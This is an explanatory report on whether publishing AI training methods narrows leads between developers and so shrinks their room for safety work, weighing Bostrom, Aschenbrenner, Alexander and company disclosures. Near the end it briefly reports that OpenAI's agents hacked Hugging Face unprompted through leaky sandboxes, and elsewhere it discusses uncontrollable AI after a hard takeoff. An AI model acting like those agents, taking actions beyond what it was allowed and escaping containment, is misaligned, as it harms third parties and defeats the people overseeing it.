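# How openness about AI training methods affects races between developers and their room for safety

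## What developers can disclose, and what a lead is

Openness about AI training methods means publishing the algorithms, code, data recipes and training procedures that others could use to build a comparable AI system. Some developers of large AI models publish long technical reports along with their code and data. Others tell the public a great deal about what a model can do but almost nothing about how they made it.

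What developers disclose affects safety because they compete. A company well ahead of its rivals can hold back a dangerous system while it runs more tests, or offer a slower version with tighter restrictions. A company with rivals close behind is less able to do either. Publishing methods helps those rivals catch up, which is a reason for secrecy, but it also affects how much developers fear one another and how well they can see what is coming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the question directly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and knew of no earlier academic work that had done so.

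### Training methods and how they spread

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. A training method is everything a developer decides about that process, and a frontier method is one used to train the most capable models of its day. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole process for six of the group's models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web text, code and mathematics. This stage uses most of the computing power, so the team first ran small experiments to decide how large a correction to make at each step and what mixture of data to use. Mid-training continues with more carefully selected text and trains the model to handle longer documents.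 Post-training improves particular skills, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the weights are adjusted to favour what succeeded. For its largest model, the team trained five specialists this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes.

Much of the cost of developing a method comes from finding out which of these choices work. A rival who reads the answer can skip the failed runs. Bostrom calls software and knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods, an economists' term meaning that one developer's use leaves just as much for the next, and an extra user costs very little.

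Developers have built on each other's published work on Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training. Its inventors published it in 2024. By February 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had worked out and published the adjustments that large models require, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. In July 2025 Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that a further modification had let it pre-train a model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the error measure. A competitor, DeepSeek, then used Muon for most of the parameters in its next flagship model and published its settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

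Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, recorded when new methods entered the code of seven open-source packages that developers use for reinforcement learning. GSPO, an algorithm from July 2025, entered the first package three days after its paper appeared and four more within the week. The median delay was about 30 days among recent methods that entered at least one package. The inventors were seldom needed to add their methods. For methods now in three or more packages, named outsiders wrote 40 of the 70 additions and the papers' own authors wrote 6.

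Those figures describe the successful papers, but only 37 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general method had it included in any package. Of those 37, 41 per cent had tested their method on models with 30 billion parameters or more, against 10 per cent of the rest. Pan treats this only as an association. But if it reflects what engineers look for, methods from leading developers would be likely to spread, since these developers can test at a scale that few academics can afford.

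Copying a published method still takes some effort. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that others often can't reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on finely tuned settings and on the hardware. Bostrom likewise expects the originator of an idea to have a short effective monopoly while others implement it. Publishing a method also doesn't give other developers the chips to run it. Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, unequal access to computing power and data would account for most of the remaining differences between them.

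### Kinds of openness

Developers can disclose more than their methods. Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and distinguishes openness about science and source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and a project's goals and governance. Each can be partial. A laboratory can publish a paper but withhold the code, or publish both but withhold the data. At the extreme, he imagines webcams and microphones that let outsiders follow research conversations live.

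He thinks openness about safety techniques is plainly good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. His view of openness about capabilities is mixed. He expects openness about science and source code to bring near-term benefits, but fears it would make competition closer once AI becomes very advanced. Krakovna sorts the same items into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the make-up of ethics boards), and thinks developers should decide on each item separately.

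For the effect on races, the distinctions that matter most are between methods, weights and capabilities.

Openness about methods gives others the means to build a comparable system. *K2-Horizon* is one of the most open releases so far. The K2 Team released the training data, the code for each stage, the logs of 58 training runs, 380 intermediate snapshots of the models, and the finished weights.

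Releasing a model's weights lets others run it, adapt it and study its behaviour, but the weights do not contain instructions for making the next model. Researchers constantly build on Alibaba's Qwen models, yet *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on open search systems, does not count the resulting models as fully open because the details of Qwen's original training are unavailable. *Puro-2B* (2026), a study of low-cost training, distinguishes two kinds of release that are both commonly called "open models". An "open-weight" release lacks the data and training state that outsiders would need to reconstruct the run, while an "open-recipe" release aims to supply them or a way to rebuild them.

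Openness about capabilities means telling others what a developer's systems can do, including unreleased ones, without explaining how it made them. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's launch, that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's internal scale. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A rival learns from this that such a system is possible and that OpenAI has one, but learns very little about how to train its own.

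The three can come out on different dates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the company's new model on 16 July 2026 with pages of test results, promised the weights by 27 July, and left the fuller account of training to a later report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) covers the subsequent release of the weights, the technical report and parts of the company's software. But the first announcement had already named the main components of the design and put the model's gain in efficiency over its predecessor at about 2.5 times. Gains of that kind, where better methods get the same capability from less computing power, are called algorithmic progress.

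### Who publishes methods in late 2026

The American companies with the strongest models largely keep their methods private. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers safety and capabilities at great length but describes training in two short, general paragraphs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate filing for the European Union, adds that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens (the top bracket on the form), that some of it came from the public web archive Common Crawl, and that earlier GPT models generated part of the synthetic data. This is too little information to train a model from. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and the company's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers training data and process in less than a page.

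Google follows the same pattern. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to an earlier model's card for architecture and training data, and its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes the architecture in one sentence. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models, but NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Gemma 4 only outlines the training data and marks several other fields "Undisclosed".

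Detailed accounts of methods come mostly from developers further back in the race. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number and size of the model's layers, the learning-rate schedule, the order in which the company lengthened the training texts, and two remedies for unstable training, which the company says it is sharing so that others can explore why they work. The paper is far vaguer about data, giving only a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and a list of broad categories. Moonshot AI also publishes technical reports. The K2 Team discloses more than either company, though its largest model still has a marked gap in expert-level scientific reasoning.

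Developers were more open when the debate began. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that most leading developers worked with a high degree of openness, and that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly posted their latest work. By December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself. The average company scored 40 out of 100 across the whole index, well below the year before (Stanford, 2025). That total is a poor guide to openness about methods because it also covers other topics, such as how people use the models and how the models affect society. Anthropic, for example, did not publish its training recipes but still rose into the top two of the six companies scored in all three editions.

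So most published methods come from followers, the developers behind the leader. Anthropic can read DeepSeek's report but has published no equivalent. There are exceptions. For example, DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for one of its two remedies for unstable training, a cap on certain internal values. When a follower publishes, the leader loses nothing and may pick up an idea. The dispute about safety is mainly over what would happen if the leader published its methods too.

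### Race, lead and safety margin

In this report, a race is a competition in which each developer gains from being ahead and can move faster by doing less safety work. Competition gives developers no reason to skip safety work that neither slows them down nor makes their systems perform worse.

A lead is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next, in time or in capability. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and has a new system that works but needs six more months of work to make it safe. If the leader does that work while the follower continues developing its own system, the leader will still be three months ahead when it finishes. Bostrom also uses a figure of six months, for control work that can begin only when the rest of the system is finished.

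Now suppose the leader publishes its training methods, which saves the follower six months of research and cuts the lead to three months. The safety work still takes six months, so a leader that completes it will finish three months after the follower. If the leader does only half the safety work, the two will finish at the same time.

The safety margin is the delay or loss of performance that a leader can accept for the sake of safety and still stay ahead. In this example, publication cuts it from just under nine months to just under three. A developer that leads by *L* months and whose safety work takes *s* months stays ahead only if *s* is less than *L*. Similarly, any performance it gives up for safety must be less than its advantage. Bostrom considers a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large advantage could use and still stay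 ahead.

The arithmetic rests on three disputable assumptions. The first is that the follower would skip the safety work. If it also stopped for six months, the leader would keep its three-month lead. The second is that *s* is fixed, although outside researchers who had read the published methods might shorten it. The third is that the lead is a known number, which it rarely is. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that it trailed the best models on reasoning tasks by about three to six months. Moonshot AI conceded that Kimi K3 was behind Claude Fable 5 overall, but in its own results K3 scored lower on a very hard academic exam (43.5 against 53.3) and higher on a test of long programming jobs (42 against 35). These comparisons also include only models that rivals can see, so a developer with a stronger system in-house has a longer lead than the public scores suggest.

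Publication could change such a race in four ways. First, it could change the size of the lead, as in the example, by affecting diffusion, the spread of methods from the developer that found them to others. Second, the number of competitors may rise, because groups that could never have made all the discoveries themselves can enter by using other developers' work. Third, hostility between developers may fall if each expects to share in whatever the winner achieves. Theorists of these races use the word enmity for how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Fourth, developers learn more about their rivals' progress, and may relax or hurry depending on what they learn.

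People who agree on all this still disagree about policy, mostly because they weigh the channels differently. Advocates of secrecy argue that publishing methods shrinks the leader's advantage and draws in more competitors, until nobody has time for safety work. Advocates of publication argue that it lowers the stakes of losing, reduces fear of rivals and prevents hidden jumps in capability. People in between want developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they make them safe, but keep their training methods secret.

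## The case for keeping methods secret

The main argument for secrecy is that a careful developer in the lead needs time to make its systems safe, and publishing its methods lets rivals catch up before it has finished. Bostrom, who laid out this argument in 2017, judged that closer competition would make advanced AI harder to control, though he called his conclusions tentative and also saw benefits in openness.

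### How shared methods tighten a race

If developers all had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expects more of them to have systems near the state of the art, which would make for a closer race in the last stage.

Publication helps small groups in particular. Bostrom shows why with a model he admits is too simple to be realistic, in which a developer needs several key ideas to build advanced AI and finds each one independently. Suppose there are five ideas, and a small group has a 50 per cent chance of finding any one of them in time, against 90 per cent for a large company. If each must find all five alone, the small group's chance of success is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) and the company's is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If other developers have already published four of the ideas, the chances rise to 50 and 90 per cent, which reduces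 the company's advantage from almost twenty times the small group's chance to less than twice.

A close race matters because some safety work, like the six months of control work in Bostrom's example, can only be done once the rest of the system is finished. A leader that paused to do this work with a rival two months behind would probably lose the lead to a less careful team, and perhaps any influence over what happened next.

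A close race also makes it harder to use a safe system that performs worse. A leader with a large advantage can tolerate even a hundredfold slowdown for a while, until engineers find a safe design that runs at full speed. If no such design exists, Bostrom thinks the leader might use the time to secure a worldwide arrangement that stops anyone from launching faster, unsafe systems. A leader with a close rival would not have that time.

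The number of competitors matters too, because one careless developer near the front is enough to put pressure on the rest. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers is willing is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27 per cent for three developers and 65 per cent for ten. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, and adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

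Bostrom doubts some people's hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Developers who share code are likely to build similar systems, and these could all have the same flaw in their controls.

He also worries about speed, though he gives this less weight. Researchers would probably share much of their safety work anyway, so more openness would speed up capabilities work more than safety work. Safety could then fall behind even if no developer overtook another.

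### From GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI made the argument briefly in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released when the model launched in March. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It did not explain how publishing these details would harm safety, or how much weight it gave each reason. But it promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

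Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much fuller case in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that algorithmic progress lets developers do about three times as much with the same computing power each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth about ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. Aschenbrenner thought American companies could gain an advantage of that size over Chinese ones if they guarded their methods. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

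He was mainly worried about theft, but publishing a method gives rivals the same information. He thought the room for safety depended on the length of the lead. A lead of one to two years would give "at least a reasonable margin to get safety right", while one to two months would leave no margin. With the longer lead, a developer could spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) just when AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the essay's assumptions about how soon AI would match people at complex knowledge work, but the argument about leads does not depend on that date.

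In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic likewise tied safety to having a lead. It warned that if American and Chinese developers were neck and neck, they would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The company wants the United States to have a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. Its proposals cover chips, access to American models and exports, but include no rule against publishing methods.

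Anthropic defended secrecy more directly that autumn. METR, an outside evaluator of AI developers, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

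American officials also treat a close rival as a reason not to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is Bostrom's point about pausing, applied to countries. It suggests how a government might respond when a developer asks for a pause, though it doesn't prove that a pause is impossible.

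The case for secrecy assumes that secrecy preserves a developer's lead, that the developer can use that lead to work on safety, and that it is careful enough to do so.

### If methods leak anyway

Secrecy does little if rivals get the methods anyway. Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American companies was so poor that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the American supply chain for AI as highly exposed to espionage, partly because data centres rely on components made in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

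The gap between closed and open models is not large. DeepSeek, which publishes much of its method, put its own lag at about three to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic made a similar estimate for the gap between countries, putting American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. By then the leading American companies had been withholding their methods for years, but they still did not have the one-to-two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted.

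That doesn't show secrecy failed, since nobody knows how small the gap would be if those companies had published everything. He had also called for much stronger security than they had at the time. But followers have other ways to catch up. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. If Anthropic is right about how much distillation matters, keeping methods secret doesn't block one of the main ways followers catch up.

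Anthropic also argues that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power but can't replace it. If so, a leader's published methods would help a follower with plenty of chips more than one with few. They might most help other large American developers, which are also the leader's closest rivals. A company six months ahead of China would still feel pressure from an American competitor six weeks behind it.

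Defenders of secrecy argue that companies can keep secrets if they try. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and points to trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation. He accepts that strict security might slow research somewhat, but would rather have American companies advance at 90 per cent of their speed and keep the results than advance at full speed and lose them all.

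The second reply is that a few months may be decisive. If the safety work takes six months and secrecy extends the lead from five months to seven, the developer can finish the work instead of abandoning it. This is a good reply when the lead is already close to the time required. But if only finished safety work is useful, extending a lead from two months to four achieves nothing. If partial work also reduces the risk, every extra month helps.

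### What a leader could do with the time

A lead helps safety only if there is useful safety work to do in the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that this was not the case in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to "performing experiments on bacteria" to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are far better subjects, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

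American developers' current lead is much shorter than a year or two, so secrecy alone is unlikely to extend it that far. Amodei proposes pacing, or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on this, with governments' help, and then to seek agreement with China. Secrecy could still help by making it harder for developers outside an agreement to catch up while the others slow down.

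### Safety or commercial advantage

Companies already have a commercial reason to hide their methods from competitors, so they give up little by citing safety as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's May paper, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question. The campaign against distillation has drawn similar suspicion. Advocates quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) warned that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on open-weight models that were not derived from American ones. Such restrictions would protect American companies from honest competition as well as from copying.

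Bostrom noted that most groups will probably think they are exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety, whether or not they are, so they can easily rationalise excluding outsiders.

Secrecy lengthens a lead by the same amount whatever the motive, so a selfish motive doesn't make the argument about leads wrong. But the motive does affect whether the leader will use the lead for safety. If the leader is careless and a follower is careful, secrecy protects the wrong developer. Rendall and colleagues raise a related doubt about countries, arguing that at most one can win a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

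The two motives would lead a company to act differently in some ways. A company that cared only about its commercial position would withhold anything useful to a competitor, including safety techniques, and would have little reason to let outsiders inspect its work. A company that kept secrets for the sake of safety would publish safety techniques that didn't reveal too much else, and would show its methods in confidence to people who could check its claims but wouldn't compete with it.

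Anthropic has done some of what the safety motive would predict. It said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In the October assessment, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and note important evidence that it was not allowed to discuss. The redactions fit either motive, since both would lead the company to hide research methods from rivals. In December 2026, Anthropic also disclosed how its models' error in predicting text had fallen over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented this as a contribution to shared measures for pacing and noted that developers rarely release such data.

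The record on safety research is less clear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic's strategy includes publishing safety innovations so that other companies can adopt them. Yet *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based on multiple accounts, reports that leading developers keep at least some of their safety research internal. The post states this confidently but explains the reasons much more tentatively. It says they may be harmless, for example because some safety techniques may reveal too much about how a company trains its models.

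Stronger evidence would come from choices that cost a company money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That is the company's own account, and an outsider would want to know how long each delay lasted, what safety work the company did in that time, and how close its rivals were.

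## The case for publishing methods

If methods stay secret, everyone outside the leading company has to trust it to use its lead well. Supporters of publication think that is too much to ask. They argue that publication lowers the stakes of losing the race, eases suspicion, stops one group from controlling the technology, and lets outsiders find faults that insiders miss.

### Keeping AI out of one group's hands

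OpenAI grew out of a worry about Google. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world.

The two men launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The wording may have been more cautious at first. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), written at the time, quotes the website as saying "as is possible safely" rather than "as possible".

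Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), then argued against it. Altman said that in ordinary life most people are good, and together they contain the few who are not. He thought many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional bad actor, but nothing could restrain a person who alone had a vastly more powerful system.

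Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, makes a more political version of the argument. In June 2026 he told a United Nations audience that all of people's dealings with the digital world would soon go through AI. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that he warned that control by a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would endanger democracy, human rights and cultural diversity. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model alone, so he wants them to build one together. In his Project Tapestry, partners would train a shared model by exchanging parameters while each kept its own data. This approach is less open than the K2 Team's release, which included the training data.

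DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks more about wide access than about power. The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that he expects to keep the company's most advanced models open and thinks openness and profit can coexist. A leaked transcript of a talk to investors, published in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), gives fuller reasons. The speaker says the market is large enough to share, more people should be able to afford good models, and restraint improves the company's chances of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The transcript was produced with speech-recognition software and edited by AI, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

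Another DeepSeek employee, the engineer Gao Xi, gave speed as the reason for publishing the software that runs the company's finished models. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) quotes Gao as saying that in AI competition "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time". This attitude is friendly to rivals, but reaching AGI sooner also leaves less time to prepare for it.

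Publishing methods doesn't distribute chips, so Bostrom expects it to tie influence over advanced AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. Some people would prefer that to control by whichever laboratory happened to make a secret breakthrough, but it is still far from giving everyone a share of that influence. For example, according to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has computing power at about a tenth of the leading American level, and China lags mainly because of that shortage.

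Bostrom also describes a case in which publication would have the opposite of the effect its supporters want. If computing power were plentiful and only one last idea were missing, a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and take control.

Openness can also be dangerous if it succeeds in spreading AI capabilities widely. Altman's hope that many good actors will contain a few bad ones requires defence to be about as easy as attack. Bostrom asks what would happen if advanced biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but very expensive to protect against one. If many independent groups could make the microbe, he would expect one to release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. Such technologies are safer with a few holders who can coordinate than with many who can't. Bostrom therefore distinguishes a small group capturing the future from the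 world having some authority able to settle its worst conflicts, which people often confuse. One can oppose the first and still want the second, and openness makes both less likely.

LeCun sees much less danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that recent incidents involving AI agents were "totally preventable". In November 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reported his accusation that Amodei exaggerates the dangers so that governments will outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. LeCun's argument about democracy answers Bostrom's about microbes only if advanced AI will be easy to control, in which case having many holders is a small drawback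 compared with a monopoly.

### Alexander's rebuttal and the replies to it

In his essay, published six days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander argued that its founders worried too much about a villain using AI and too little about an AI that nobody could control. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins unless Dr. Good has a head start, which might come from attracting the best researchers. If Dr. Good publishes the basic principles before finishing the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download them and launch at once, so the most careless developer would determine how soon such a system is launched.

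Alexander accepted that wide access would help if AI improved slowly and were easy to control. But he took seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to superhuman within weeks, leaving no period in which many similar AIs could keep one another in check. He also didn't think the threat of monopoly justified the risk of wide access, because a government would notice a company that was slowly becoming too powerful and break it up. A company could overtake the government unnoticed only if AI improved extremely fast, and in that case he thought giving everyone the research would be worse.

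Bill Hibbard, an advocate of transparency in AI, answered him in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. It would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which would limit how fast it could improve and make it hard to hide. Governments could therefore find and stop a secret project if the public demanded it. Hibbard expected a few large AIs, whereas OpenAI's founders expected a balance among many equal ones. He wanted openness so that the public could watch the owners of these large AIs, who could use them to manipulate people. He also asked how anyone would know whether Dr. Good had good intentions.

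Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open-source AI project OpenCog, thought the case for publishing depended on how complicated advanced AI turned out to be. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he conceded that if it rested on one simple trick, there was a reasonable case for secrecy, assuming one trusted whoever held the secret. But he expected a complicated system with many parts, developed over years. He argued that employees changing jobs would leak its secrets anyway, and that a large community could improve parts that no company cared about. He admitted that openness made malicious people more likely to get the technology, but he thought secrecy made other disasters more likely, because well-meaning or commercially minded groups would be working with a less robust system.

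In January 2016 OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately to Musk and the other founders about Alexander's essay and conceded much of its argument. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever agreed that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He still favoured sharing everything in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

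Alexander has since softened his view and is now neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explained that he had objected to OpenAI's original plan because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to run a leading laboratory. He hadn't yet understood how much computing power training would take. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which he thinks would give their developers time to warn of a danger and prepare for it.

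He changed his mind about weights, which he now fears less because people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. Publishing detailed training methods would remove part of that obstacle for any company with enough chips. Hibbard's point about computing power has held up well as an answer to the worry about a lone Dr. Amoral with a download, but a careless company with a large data centre is still a problem.

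### Whether developers can trust a promise to share

Bostrom gives an argument for openness based on developers' incentives. The more developers and their backers expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race, the less reason they have to put speed before safety, and the easier they should find it to cooperate.

Suppose two developers are evenly matched and winning is worth 100. One of them can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent by skipping safety work, but this creates a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If the loser gets nothing, caution is worth 50 (0.5 × 100) and haste is worth 54 (0.9 × 0.6 × 100), so the developer will rush. If the loser gets 50, caution is worth 75 and haste 72, so the developer will do the safety work even though it is no more altruistic than before.

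Publishing today could lead developers to expect future openness. Bostrom suggests that openness might become a norm among researchers, or that companies might make commitments they can't easily abandon, which would keep more advanced systems open too. But he also recognizes that a developer might sensibly publish while AI is still far from dangerous and plan to stop later. If it can stop, its rivals have no reason to count on a share of what comes next. They can keep the methods it has already published, but those matter least at the end of the race.

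OpenAI did stop. Within eight years of the 2015 statement, it withheld GPT-4's training method, so a rival that read the statement as a promise would have been wrong. Sutskever had written in the same 2016 email that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said that "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after Musk sued. His lawsuit called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024).

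Others have moved the same way. Musk went on to found xAI, and Hibbard had praised Google DeepMind for open-sourcing its work, but Stanford's index gave xAI and Google no points for information about the model itself. However, LeCun has kept arguing for openness since leaving Meta, and DeepSeek still publishes detailed reports. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, but the letter doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing anything about its methods.

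Sutskever's distinction raises a fair question about whether Bostrom's argument supports publishing methods. The expectation of sharing the benefits calms a rival, and a developer could promise to share them without publishing how it trains its models. Bostrom lists other ways to align developers' interests, such as owning stock in one another, joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. Shared ownership would also be harder to undo than a habit of publishing. Bostrom's 2017 slides recommend openness for now, together with the ability to withhold algorithms until it is safe to share them and a credible commitment to share benefits and influence.

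### Faults that insiders miss

Hibbard used Volkswagen as an example of what secrecy can hide. The company misrepresented what its emissions software did, and trade secrecy protected the false claim. Goertzel also worried about honest mistakes. He thought commercial goals would lead even well-meaning developers to overlook certain risks, and that a varied group of outsiders would be less biased.

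Outsiders who can read the methods can also use them to build more powerful systems, so it isn't obvious that publishing helps safety more than it helps capability. Bostrom tentatively suggests that it might. A team soon learns if its model is less capable than it hoped, because the model fails at tasks. It gets much less feedback about safety and may find out that it was wrong only when something fails badly. Wishful thinking and groupthink can therefore distort a team's view of safety more, and outside criticism should do more good there. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety because its benefits go to everyone, while a company's staff have stronger selfish reasons to improve performance. Bostrom adds that the opposite could be true for an unusually altruistic group, since outsiders might care less about safety than its members do.

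Outsiders need to see the training methods to find some faults but not others. If a company trains a model with a scoring program that rewards wrong answers, someone who can read the program may spot the mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, an outside security expert could have helped but would have needed to see the sandboxes, and the training methods would have been of little use.

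Outside study can also improve capabilities. DeepSeek hopes outsiders will explain why its two fixes for unstable training work. If they do, training might become more predictable, but DeepSeek's competitors could also train larger models.

The shared flaw that worries Bostrom could spread quickly. If GSPO had contained a hidden flaw, five open-source packages would have had it within about a week. A correction could spread the same way, but only after someone noticed the flaw. Until then, the many AIs that Altman hoped would restrain a dangerous one might all fail in the same way.

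Secrecy doesn't guarantee a variety of AI systems, since a single developer might run many copies of one model. Publishing methods would probably lead to more developers but make their systems more similar, and Bostrom is unsure whether this would increase diversity overall. He also doubts that diversity would be enough to protect people. Different systems can interact unexpectedly, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Rival AIs could also compete with one another without any of them serving human interests. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

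### Secrecy and suspicion

A developer that can't see what its rival is doing has to guess how large its lead is. If it believes the rival is one month behind when the true gap is six, it may skip five months of testing that it had time to do. Goertzel warned that a closed military project could easily lead to an arms race, and that the public would suspect a closed commercial system of manipulating people for the benefit of a small elite.

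Published methods can correct some of these guesses, but they give an incomplete picture. A technical report describes a finished model and needn't reveal what the developer has trained since, or how many chips it has on order. A worried rival may also learn from the report that the gap is smaller than it thought, which gives it a reason to hurry.

Published methods don't reveal a rival's intentions either. Google was regularly publishing its AI research in 2015, yet Altman still wanted someone else to develop advanced AI first. He feared that only Google would be able to use it, and no paper about algorithms could have reassured him. When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Suspicion of Google had led to one new competitor and the promise of another, even though Google was fairly open. *OpenAI makes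 humanity less safe*, an early critique, argued that having a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous. It also argued that OpenAI, by sharing its results, was helping to create more competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

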